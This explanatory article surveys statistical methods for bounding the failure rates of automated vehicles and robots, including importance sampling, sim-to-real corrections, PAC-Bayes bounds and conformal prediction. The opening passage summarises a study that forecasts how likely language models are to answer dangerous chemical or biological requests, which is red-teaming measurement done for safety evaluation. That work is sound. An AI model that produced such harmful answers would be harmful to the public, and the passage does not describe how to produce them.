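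Their method converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S*(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line.

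If *p* is the probability that the worst request produces a harmful answer, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method would forecast 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The largest set would then contain a request that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten, even though no request in the smallest set was likely to produce one.

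In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested four models. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, versus 72% for the simpler one.

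Jones and colleagues made better forecasts of how common dangerous requests would be. Their predictions of the fraction of requests whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of six. In a smaller experiment, they let a model write complete answers and counted the harmful ones. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would draw a harmful answer more than half the time.

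These errors are large compared with those of importance sampling, and the forecasts have no confidence level. The largest extrapolation spanned about three orders of magnitude. The researchers also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the experiments provide no evidence about new kinds of request.

The method would be harder to apply to a vehicle. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so Jones and colleagues could often calculate a tiny probability directly. A car's developers would have to estimate the probability by repeating a scenario many times, or measure something else in its place, such as the shortest distance to another vehicle. They would also have to assume that failures are more extreme versions of observed near misses. A line fitted to TaxiNet's errors along the rest of the runway, for example, would not have predicted its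 failure at the runway crossing.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

More simulated runs give a more precise estimate of how often the system fails in the simulator, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the real world. If simulated tyres grip too well, the estimated rate of skidding will be too low no matter how many runs there are.

Engineers can measure the difference by testing the same cases in both places. Let *Yᵢ* be the result of a real trial and *Sᵢ* the result of a simulation of the same case. With *n* such pairs and *N* further simulations, the estimate of real performance is

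(1/*N*) Σ *Sⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *Sᵢ*).

The first average comes from the large set of simulations, and the second is the correction from the pairs.

Suppose that a simulated robot succeeds in 95% of 10,000 runs. In 100 paired cases, the simulated robot succeeds 93 times and the real one 85 times. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 87%. Without the simulator, the estimate would have been 85%. The simulator raises the estimate because the 100 cases were slightly harder than average, since the simulated robot succeeded in 93% of them but in 95% of all its runs.

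The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, provided the paired cases are a random sample from the same environment distribution as the rest. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. The size of this effect depends on the correlation *ρ* between real and simulated results, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, a technique that statisticians call control variates. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

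(1/*n*) [1 − *ρ*² *N*/(*N* + *n*)] Var(*Y*).

With unlimited simulation, the expression in square brackets becomes 1 − *ρ*². At a correlation of 0.9 it equals 0.19, so engineers need about a fifth as many real trials for the same precision. The table compares this with the simple version, which gives the simulated results full weight. The table assumes unlimited simulation and equal variance in the real and simulated results.

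| Correlation | Real trials needed, best weight | Real trials needed, full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 140% |
| 0 | 100% | 200% |

At full weight, a simulator with a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than real trials alone.

### Results with cars and robots

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested the method on automated driving. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives and can generate new camera views when the simulated car leaves the original path. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 paired drives and 781 further simulations. The correlation was 0.995, and they calculated that they would have needed 807 real drives to match the result without simulation. With a correlation that high, the small number of simulations was the main limit on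 precision.

They had much less success with a four-legged robot. They measured the error between its actual and commanded speeds in 200 paired trials and 400 further simulations. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command raised the correlation to 0.62. But training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance was only about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

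Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used paired trials to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a photograph. They scored each trial from 0 (failed to grasp the object) to 1 (completed the task).

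One control program learned from 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato, and the researchers measured how well it handled other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the narrower interval by about 25%. For π₀, a general-purpose robot program that the researchers trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

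These savings are smaller than the table suggests, probably in part because Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that guarantee the stated confidence level even for small samples. They warn that the usual control variates calculation estimates its variance from the data, so with few pairs its intervals may contain the true value less often than they should. Their own guarantee assumes that all the objects come from one distribution, which was only approximately true because the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital library.

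The least successful experiment left out the most difficult starting position, and π₀ then performed well with nearly all objects. The correlation fell to −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit. The few remaining differences between real trials were too subtle for the simulator to predict. A well-developed safety-critical system is likely to present the same problem, because it succeeds in almost every trial.

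*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the correction to training, using simulated experience to improve a system's real-world performance without assuming the simulator is accurate.

### Why pairs do not settle rare failures

All the driving and robot experiments estimated averages, such as a typical distance or score. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes is also critical, but leave it to other methods.

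Paired trials cannot confirm a very low failure probability unless there are very many of them. Suppose importance sampling gives a simulated failure probability of one in a million, and 300 paired trials contain no failures in either the simulator or the real world. The correction is then zero, but by the rule of three, the real system could still fail in up to 1% of cases where the simulated one succeeds. The evidence therefore supports only an upper bound of about 1% on the real failure probability, which is 10,000 times the simulated figure.

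Engineers can narrow this gap by also choosing dangerous cases for the real trials and weighting the results as in importance sampling. The track tests with virtual traffic did this and needed fewer than 200 runs. Simulating the other vehicles avoided the danger of real collisions, but testing for failures that begin in the cameras or other sensors would require physical objects or convincing artificial sensor data.

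A simulator may also be accurate in some conditions and misleading in others. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* that developers state a *validity domain* for each part of a simulator, meaning the conditions in which it is accurate enough for its purpose. They express this domain as a contract, a statement that a component gives a guarantee whenever an assumption holds. A tyre model might guarantee braking distances accurate to within 5%, assuming that the road is dry and the car is travelling below 100 kilometres per hour. Software could then reject that model for a test on ice. It could also monitor a running simulation and flag the result if the car reached 100 kilometres per hour.

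### Learned world models

Engineers build conventional simulators from equations of motion, digital objects and recorded drives. A *world model* is a neural network trained largely on video to generate what happens next in a scene. It can produce new surroundings from a written description and change them in response to the actions of the system under test.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One demonstration begins with a recorded event and continues with generated images as Waymo's software avoids a vehicle travelling the wrong way. The French technology site Clubic describes other scenes with floods, an elephant crossing a city street and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. A Waymo spokeswoman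 told the transport news outlet TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed.

World models are useful for finding failures, but the scenes they generate are hard to use for estimating the probability of failure. Importance sampling would require knowing how often each scene occurs in normal driving, and nobody has reliable figures for events as rare as an elephant on a city street. Engineers also cannot easily stage a real flood or a wrong-way lorry to check whether the car would respond as it did in the simulation. If the software fails in a generated scene, they have to decide whether they have found a fault in the car or an error in the images.

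Badithela and colleagues note that world models can hallucinate objects or movements that make no physical sense, and still have difficulty reproducing real motion accurately. According to *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk summary from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for minutes at a time. That is long enough for a single manoeuvre but not for a full journey. Badithela and colleagues recommend comparing world models with real robots through paired trials.

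### An international standard for virtual tests

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough to support safety claims about automated vehicles. *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 2026) reports that it is the first international qualification scheme of its kind. Researchers at the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

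The standard provides for qualification at three levels:

- **Performance** of the simulation environment.
- **Development**, meaning the process by which its makers produced it.
- **Usage**, meaning how testers apply it.

It makes sense to assess how testers use a simulator as well as how it performs, because even an accurate simulator can give misleading results outside the conditions for which its makers validated it. Qualifying the simulator does not show that the vehicle is safe, so a developer must show that separately.

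Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under United Nations Regulation No. 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it developed further to cover the latest advances in simulation.

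## Guarantees for new environments drawn from the same source

If a delivery robot completes a thousand runs in one hospital, those runs are good evidence about its next run there. But for predicting how the robot will perform in a hospital it has never entered, they amount to a single observation, because they all took place among the same corridors, doors and lights.

Several methods infer performance in new environments by treating each environment as one data point. An *environment* here means surroundings that many runs can share, such as a building, a layout of obstacles or an object that a robot arm must grasp. The methods assume that the new environment comes from the same source as the tested ones, so that old and new environments are exchangeable.

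### Why a thousand runs can count as one

Suppose a robot never fails in nine hospitals out of ten and always fails in the tenth, where its sensors cannot detect the glass doors. If developers test it a thousand times in one randomly chosen hospital, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, although the failure probability in a randomly chosen hospital is 10%. One run in each of a thousand randomly chosen hospitals would produce about 100 failures.

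Most buildings differ less than this, and repeated runs then have some value. If developers make *m* runs in each of *K* environments, the variance of the measured failure rate is

*B*/*K* + *W*/(*Km*),

where *B* is the variance of the failure probability from one environment to another, and *W* is the average variance between runs in the same environment. Extra runs in the same environments reduce *W*/(*Km*) but leave *B*/*K* unchanged. If the failure probability averages 10% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 1,000 runs give these results:

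| Hospitals | Runs in each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, illustrate the same problem using schoolchildren. Children in one classroom tend to resemble each other, so a sample of many children from a few classrooms is not exchangeable with a child from a new classroom. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses the example of a medical database with several observations of each patient. Lee and colleagues replace ordinary exchangeability with a two-level condition that requires the groups to be exchangeable with each other and the observations within each group to be exchangeable too.

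Measurements within a single run also depend on each other. In their review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out that each movement limits where a robot can be next, so its successive observations are highly correlated. Collecting more of the same data does not solve this.

The number of environments matters for training as well as testing. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports an experiment with 32 environments and 120 human demonstrations in each, in which robots trained in more of the environments performed better in unseen ones. Some of the study's tests used only eight unseen environments. If the result in each environment were either a pass or a fail, a robot that passed in all eight could still fail in up to 31% of new ones, at 95% confidence.

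Researchers usually generate environments with a program, which makes the environments exchangeable by design. Developers who test in real hospitals have less control over which environments they sample. The hospitals that agree to take part may be newer or less crowded than the rest, which would be a distribution shift.

### Testing in environments held back from training

The simplest guarantee comes from environments that played no part in training. Developers first fix the *policy*, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. They then run it in *N* held-out environments and record a cost between 0 and 1 for each, where 0 means complete success and 1 means failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

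expected cost ≤ average observed cost + √[ln(1/*δ*) / (2*N*)].

For 1,000 environments and *δ* = 0.01, the added term is about 0.048. A robot that failed in 8% of the held-out environments would have an expected failure rate of at most 12.8%, at 99% confidence. When every result is either a success or a failure, the exact calculation for counted failures gives a tighter bound of about 10%. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to scores for partial success, such as when a robot delivers three parcels out of four.

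The formula does not depend on the size or design of the neural network. But the guarantee fails if developers use the held-out results to improve the policy. If they test 50 versions and keep the best, they must replace ln(1/*δ*) with ln(50/*δ*), which raises the added term to 0.065. If they repeatedly redesign the policy in response to the results, this correction no longer applies, because the list of versions was not fixed in advance.

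### Certifying a policy in its own training environments

Holding environments back for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a serious loss when each one is a real building. A certificate computed from the training environments avoids this loss, but it must account for training selecting policies that happen to do well there. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 policies in the same ten environments, and each policy has an independent 50% chance of success in each environment. There is a 62% chance that at least one policy will succeed in all ten, even though it is no better than the others.

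PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this selection. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) applied the theory to robots in three steps:

1. Before using any training environments, engineers choose a *prior* *P*₀, which gives a probability to each possible policy.
2. They train in *N* environments and choose a *posterior* *P*, which gives more probability to policies that did well.
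3. For a new environment, the robot picks a policy at random from *P*.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*C*(*P*) ≤ *Ĉ*(*P*) + √{[KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)] / (2*N*)}.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *C*(*P*) is the expected cost in a new environment from the same distribution, averaged over policies picked from *P*.
- *Ĉ*(*P*) is the average cost of those policies in the training environments.
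- *N* is the number of training environments, which must be independent draws from the distribution.
- *δ* is the allowed chance that the training environments are so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.
- KL(*P*‖*P*₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities away from the prior. For a finite list of policies it is Σ *P*(*π*) ln[*P*(*π*)/*P*₀(*π*)], summed over every policy *π*.

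If training leaves the prior unchanged, the divergence is zero. If the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and training selects one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. A divergence of 10 corresponds to choosing one policy from about 22,000 equally likely ones. The bound holds whether or not the prior reflects reality, but a prior that favours bad policies makes the divergence large and the bound loose.

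With *N* = 1,000, a divergence of 10 and *δ* = 0.01, the added term is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.097. This is about twice the 0.048 for a held-out test of equal size, but the held-out test needs 1,000 environments beyond those used for training. If only 1,000 exist in total, holding back half gives an added term of 0.068, which is still below 0.097 but leaves only 500 for training.

Majumdar and colleagues used the square-root formula for training and a tighter version for their final results. In the tighter version, the bound is the largest *q* for which

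*Ĉ* ln(*Ĉ*/*q*) + (1 − *Ĉ*) ln[(1 − *Ĉ*)/(1 − *q*)] ≤ [KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)] / *N*.

The improvement is greatest when failures are rare. If the policies never failed in training, the bound in the example above would be 1.9% instead of 9.7%. Testing in 1,000 held-out environments without a failure would give a bound of 0.46%.

### Early experiments with obstacles, objects and a drone

Majumdar and colleagues first simulated a small wheeled robot driving among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot measured distances in 20 directions and steered by one of 50 simple rules. A run counted as a failure if the robot hit anything within five seconds. They calculated bounds on the failure rates at 99% confidence and estimated the true rates from 100,000 further environments.

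| Training environments | Bound on failure rate | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The robot trained in 10,000 environments was barely better than the one trained in 100, so the extra environments mainly tightened the guarantee. With 1,000 environments, the bound was close to what a separate test would have given. If the robot had failed in 88 of 1,000 fresh environments, the exact bound would have been about 11.1%, one percentage point lower.

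More flexible policies can perform better but have a weaker guarantee. When the researchers let training adjust ten numbers freely instead of choosing among 50 rules, the true failure rate fell to 7.5% with 100 environments, but the bound rose to 22.4%.

A second simulation used a robot arm controlled by a neural network. After training on 2,000 objects from a digital library, the arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects from the same library. It grasped 82.0% of 1,000 such objects. The same network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty grasped about 78%, so in this case the penalty also improved the policy.

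The researchers then flew a 75-gram drone through real obstacle courses in a netted area. They had trained it in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee but does little to confirm it, because with so few flights the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 68% to 99%. The guarantee also covers only environments from the simulator's distribution. The drone had no obstacle sensors, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a distance sensor would have measured. The flights therefore did not test perception.

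More recent work uses the theory to design training methods. *PAC-DP* (2026) adds a PAC-Bayes penalty to the training of diffusion policies, which produce robot movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. On standard manipulation tasks and a real robot arm, the penalty raised success rates, particularly when training data were scarce. The paper's bound applies to the training loss, which measures how well the network removes noise, so it does not directly limit how often the arm fails. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines PAC-Bayes bounds with neural networks whose structure guarantees that the controlled system stays stable.

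### Dependent data in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data are long sequences in which each state depends on the one before. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that accounts for this dependence through the *mixing time* *τ*, the number of steps after which the probabilities of the system's states are close to their long-run values, whatever state it started in.

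Their bound adds the following term to the observed loss, which is the negative of the total reward:

√{*R*² (1 − *γ*^(2*H*)) *τ* [KL(*ρ*‖*μ*) + ln(√2/*δ*)] / [*T*(1 − *γ*²)]}.

Here *T* is the number of recorded sequences, *H* is their length, *R* is the largest possible reward per step, *μ* is the prior and *ρ* is the posterior. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Quadrupling the mixing time doubles the added term, and offsetting this requires four times as many sequences.

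For example, with 1,000 long sequences, a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of 10 and *δ* = 0.01, the added term is about 0.9% of the highest possible total reward if the mixing time is one step, and about 8.7% if it is 100 steps. Earlier bounds of this kind were far looser. The amount of data they required grew with 1/(1 − *γ*)⁴, which is 100 million at this discount factor. In the new bound it grows with 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100.

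The mixing time is usually unknown, so the formal guarantee depends on an estimate that the researchers cannot verify. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades, check the result against other signals and keep the highest estimate so far. An estimate that is too high only loosens the bound, but one that is too low makes the bound tighter than is justified.

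In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, the guaranteed rewards rose as the policies improved, and the policies performed about as well as those from the standard method. But the guarantee covers only new sequences in the same simulated world, and a robot that learns on one flat floor has experienced one environment, however many sequences it records.

### Choosing a design that works in every sampled case

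Engineers often have to set a few parameters in the system around a learned component, such as how far a robot should stay from detected obstacles. In *scenario optimisation*, each sampled environment imposes a constraint on these parameters, and the engineer finds the best values that satisfy all the constraints.

Suppose an engineer wants the smallest safety margin that would have prevented every collision in *N* sampled hospitals. Each hospital requires some minimum margin, so the answer is the largest of these requirements. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) defines a *support constraint* as one whose removal would change the answer. Here, the largest requirement is the only support constraint. The other hospitals do not affect the margin, but they still count as evidence, because each could have required a larger margin and did not.

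Campi and Garatti proved the main theorem in 2008. It applies to *convex* problems, in which any design midway between two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and averaging two designs never gives a cost above the average of their costs. Let *x*\* be the best design for *N* independent samples, *d* the number of values the engineer chooses, and *V*(*x*\*) the probability that a new environment violates the design's constraint. Then

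Pr[*V*(*x*\*) > *ε*] ≤ Σ C(*N*, *i*) *ε*^*i* (1 − *ε*)^(*N* − *i*), summing over *i* from 0 to *d* − 1.

A convex problem that chooses *d* values has at most *d* support constraints, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) adds that these constraints alone normally determine the solution. The chosen design can violate a new hospital's constraint only if that constraint would be a support constraint when added to those of the *N* sampled hospitals. Since the hospitals are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most *d*/(*N* + 1).

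The sum in the theorem is the same as the one for *d* − 1 failures in *N* runs, so the same sample sizes apply. To be 95% confident that a design will violate its constraint in at most 1% of new environments, an engineer needs 299 sampled environments when setting one value, 473 for two and 628 for three. Ten values require about 1,570, and 100 require about 11,700.

This makes the theorem suitable for tuning a few settings but not for training a neural network. A network with a million adjustable weights would need about 100 million environments even if its training problem were convex, which it is not. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no information when there are fewer samples than adjustable values. The theorem also requires that at least one design satisfy every sampled constraint, so if one sampled hospital has a corridor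 too narrow for any safe margin, the engineer has no solution to certify.

### Conformal prediction

The safety-margin example is also a simple case of *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) connects the two theories. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe a version with the following steps:

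1. Train the system and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose an error score, such as the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
3. Measure the score in *n* *calibration* runs, which played no part in training.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up.

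For 99 calibration runs and *α* = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. With a probability of at least 95%, the next run's error will be no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. If the runs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it is among the five largest of the 100 errors.

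At this level the method needs at least 19 runs. With 18, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but 18 runs give only 18 errors, so there is no finite limit. With 19 runs, the position is exactly 19, and the limit is the largest error observed. The new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of all 20. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on steering a robot that balances on a ball, gives the general condition as *α* ≥ 1/(*n* + 1). A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 runs.

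The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the predictions. If a system predicts pedestrians' movements badly, its calibration errors will be large, and so will the limit. A robot that must allow for an error of 10 metres in every direction may be safe but unable to move.

The choice of score determines what the guarantee covers. *Safe-Ballbot* calibrates the predicted position of an obstacle separately for each future time step. To cover all 20 steps at once with a 5% chance of error, it would have to allow only a 0.25% chance per step, which takes at least 399 calibration runs. If an engineer instead used the largest error in each run as that run's score, 19 runs would be enough, although the resulting limit might be wide.

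Lee and colleagues extended the method to several runs in each environment. They give each of *K* calibration environments a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), divided equally among its runs. The remaining weight goes to an infinite error, which represents the unknown environment. If all the runs took place in one environment, half of the weight is on the infinite error, so there is no finite limit at 95%, however many runs the robot made. A finite limit at that level requires at least 19 environments.

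### Robots calibrated on whole environments

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms without hitting chairs. A neural network drew a box around each chair it detected, and the researchers enlarged the boxes to allow for the network's errors. Each calibration room's score was the smallest enlargement that made the boxes enclose the chairs from every sampled position.

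They used the worst position for the score because calibration changes the robot's behaviour. Larger boxes make the robot choose different paths, so it sees the chairs from different angles, and errors measured along the old paths may no longer be representative. A score that covers every position remains valid whatever path the robot takes. The researchers checked only a fixed sample of positions, so the guarantee is approximate between them.

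For an 85% guarantee, the boxes needed an enlargement setting of 0.73 metres. A comparison method that averaged errors over positions gave only 0.02 metres. With the larger boxes, the robot avoided collisions in 27 of 30 real room layouts (90%). With the smaller ones, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The 95% confidence interval for the larger boxes' success rate is 73% to 98%, so 30 trials are too few to confirm the 85% guarantee, but the difference between the methods is large. The researchers had calibrated the system in simulation, and the chairs did not move.

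*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wheeled robot that has to recognise what it sees. In the simulations, the robot had to stay 4 metres from people but only half a metre from trees. It built a map and gave each square a probability for each label (person, car, truck, tree or free space). Each calibration environment's score was the worst mapping error along ten paths. For each square in a new environment, the robot listed every label that the calibrated limit could not rule out and kept the largest distance that any of those labels required.

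The researchers used 50 environments for calibration and 61 for testing.

| Target | Environments in which every list contained the true label | Missions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% |
| 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% |

The 93.4% is slightly below its target, but the difference is well within the random variation expected from 61 tests. Missions succeeded more often than the maps were fully correct because many mapping errors did not affect the robot's path.

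The same robot completed only 65.6% of missions when it trusted the most likely label for each square. Most failures involved partly hidden objects, such as a person standing behind a tree whom the software labelled as part of the tree. Treating the software's probabilities as accurate raised the success rate to 93.3% at the 95% target, but the lists then contained every true label in only 58.3% of environments. Calibration also made the robot's paths longer, averaging 74.7 metres at the 95% target, compared with 48.9 metres when it trusted the most likely labels. When the researchers changed the lighting and the arrangement of trees, the lists contained every true label in 80.3% of environments against a target of 90%, which shows that a distribution shift can break the guarantee.

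### An average guarantee or one for each environment

The basic conformal guarantee holds on average over both the calibration runs that the engineer might have drawn and the new cases that the robot might meet.

If the calibration runs happen to have unusually small errors, the limit can be too low. With 99 runs and a 95% target, about one calibration set in 20 produces a limit that covers less than 91% of new runs. To be 95% confident that a particular limit covers at least 95% of new runs, an engineer needs at least 59 calibration runs instead of 19, and with exactly 59 must set the limit at the largest error. Both robot studies used a version of the guarantee that applies to a fixed calibration set. Dixit and colleagues set its confidence level at 99%, and Sundarsingh and colleagues at 90%.

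Averaging over new cases can hide concentrated failures, as in the earlier example of an aircraft that always fails on one short stretch of runway. A robot with an average failure probability of 5% might always fail in one hospital out of 20 and never in the others. A PAC-Bayes bound or a conformal guarantee could still be correct, even though the robot would be useless to that one hospital.

No method can remove this problem without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues summarise proofs that if environments differ in a continuous feature, such as brightness, a guarantee for every exact value would require infinitely wide prediction intervals. The calibration data contain no case with exactly the same brightness as the new environment, and cases with similar brightness provide no guarantee unless we assume that similar values produce similar errors.

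There are several partial solutions:

- **Separate groups.** Engineers can calibrate separately for old and new hospitals, or for bright and dark ones. Each group needs at least 19 environments for a 95% guarantee, so ten groups need 190, and the result is still an average within each group.
- **Similar surroundings.** *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to find earlier environments that look like the current one. A robot could then expect to slide on a road that looks icy without having driven on it before, provided that similar-looking roads behave similarly.
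- **A few runs in the new environment.** *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines data from earlier groups with a limited number of observations from the new one. Its guarantee is still an average over possible new groups.
- **Repeated measurements.** When the data contain several results for each case, Lee and colleagues can control a stricter quantity that counts concentrated errors more heavily. The prediction intervals become wider, especially if the underlying predictions are poor.

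Engineers can also make reliability within an environment part of the test. Suppose a hospital passes only if the robot completes 300 runs there without a failure. If 59 randomly chosen hospitals all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of hospitals from the same source would pass the same test. Testing all 59 takes 17,700 runs, and it does not quite guarantee a low failure probability in each hospital that passes, because a less reliable robot can complete 300 runs without a failure by luck.

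## Measuring how much of the operating domain the examples cover

If one hospital in 1,000 has an unusual type of building, a random sample of 59 hospitals has a 94% chance of missing that type. Developers who know the type exists can add such a hospital to the tests. To do this systematically, engineers measure coverage by dividing the operational design domain into situations they can count and working out what share of them the tests have included.

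Coverage supports an inference to untested cases only if the system behaves similarly in cases that the engineers describe similarly, and even then it doesn't give a failure probability.

### From a written domain to a countable space

An operational design domain often starts as a short description, such as urban roads in daylight at up to 50 kilometres per hour. To measure coverage, engineers turn each condition into a parameter with a range of values. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for programming simulated driving tests with two kinds of parameter. Discrete parameters have a few possible values, such as two, four or six lanes, while continuous ones can take any value in a range, such as light intensity from 0.2 to 1.

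Engineers also group scenarios into *scenario classes*, whose members share features such as the type of junction or the presence of a pedestrian. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that sorts recorded drives into classes automatically. The method splits each recording into segments and uses logical formulas to check which features are present. A formula can require a feature to hold for most of a segment instead of all of it, which is useful with recordings from real roads.

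In one example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. If the turn, the oncoming car and the pedestrian can each be present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 classes. One recorded segment covers one of them, or 12.5%.

A set of *n* independent yes-or-no features produces 2ⁿ classes, so 20 features produce more than a million. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a one-lane road. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree, where overtaking can appear only on the branch for roads with several lanes. These two features then produce three classes instead of four. Software can compare the tree with the recordings and list every class and every pair of features that has not yet occurred.

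The percentage depends on the tree as well as the tests. If engineers added rain as a fourth independent feature to the T-junction example, coverage would fall from 12.5% to 6.25% without any change in the recordings.

### Covering pairs but not triples

Testing every combination is usually impossible, so engineers often settle for *k-wise coverage*, which requires the tests to include every combination of values for every set of *k* parameters. The four tests below give full pairwise coverage (*k* = 2) of three parameters.

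| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crossing |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crossing |
| 4 | Night | Wet | None |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but the tests include only four of the eight triples. One of the missing four is a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night. If reflections from the wet road hide pedestrians only in the dark, the car will pass all four tests and still fail in that case. Pairwise coverage is enough only if no failure requires three or more particular conditions at once.

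The attraction of *k*-wise coverage is that it needs few tests. According to *Paracosm*, if there are *N* two-valued parameters,

2^*k* (*k* ln *N* − ln *δ*)

random tests will cover every combination of *k* of them with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 20 parameters and a probability of 95%, this is 36 tests for all pairs and 96 for all triples, out of 1,048,576 complete combinations.

A continuous parameter has infinitely many values, so engineers cannot calculate the share they have tested. Paracosm uses *dispersion*, the volume of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no test, after rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1. If the tests vary light and fog but never set fog above 0.7, the dispersion is at least 0.3. The tool deliberately spaces out the values of continuous parameters because random values can leave large gaps.

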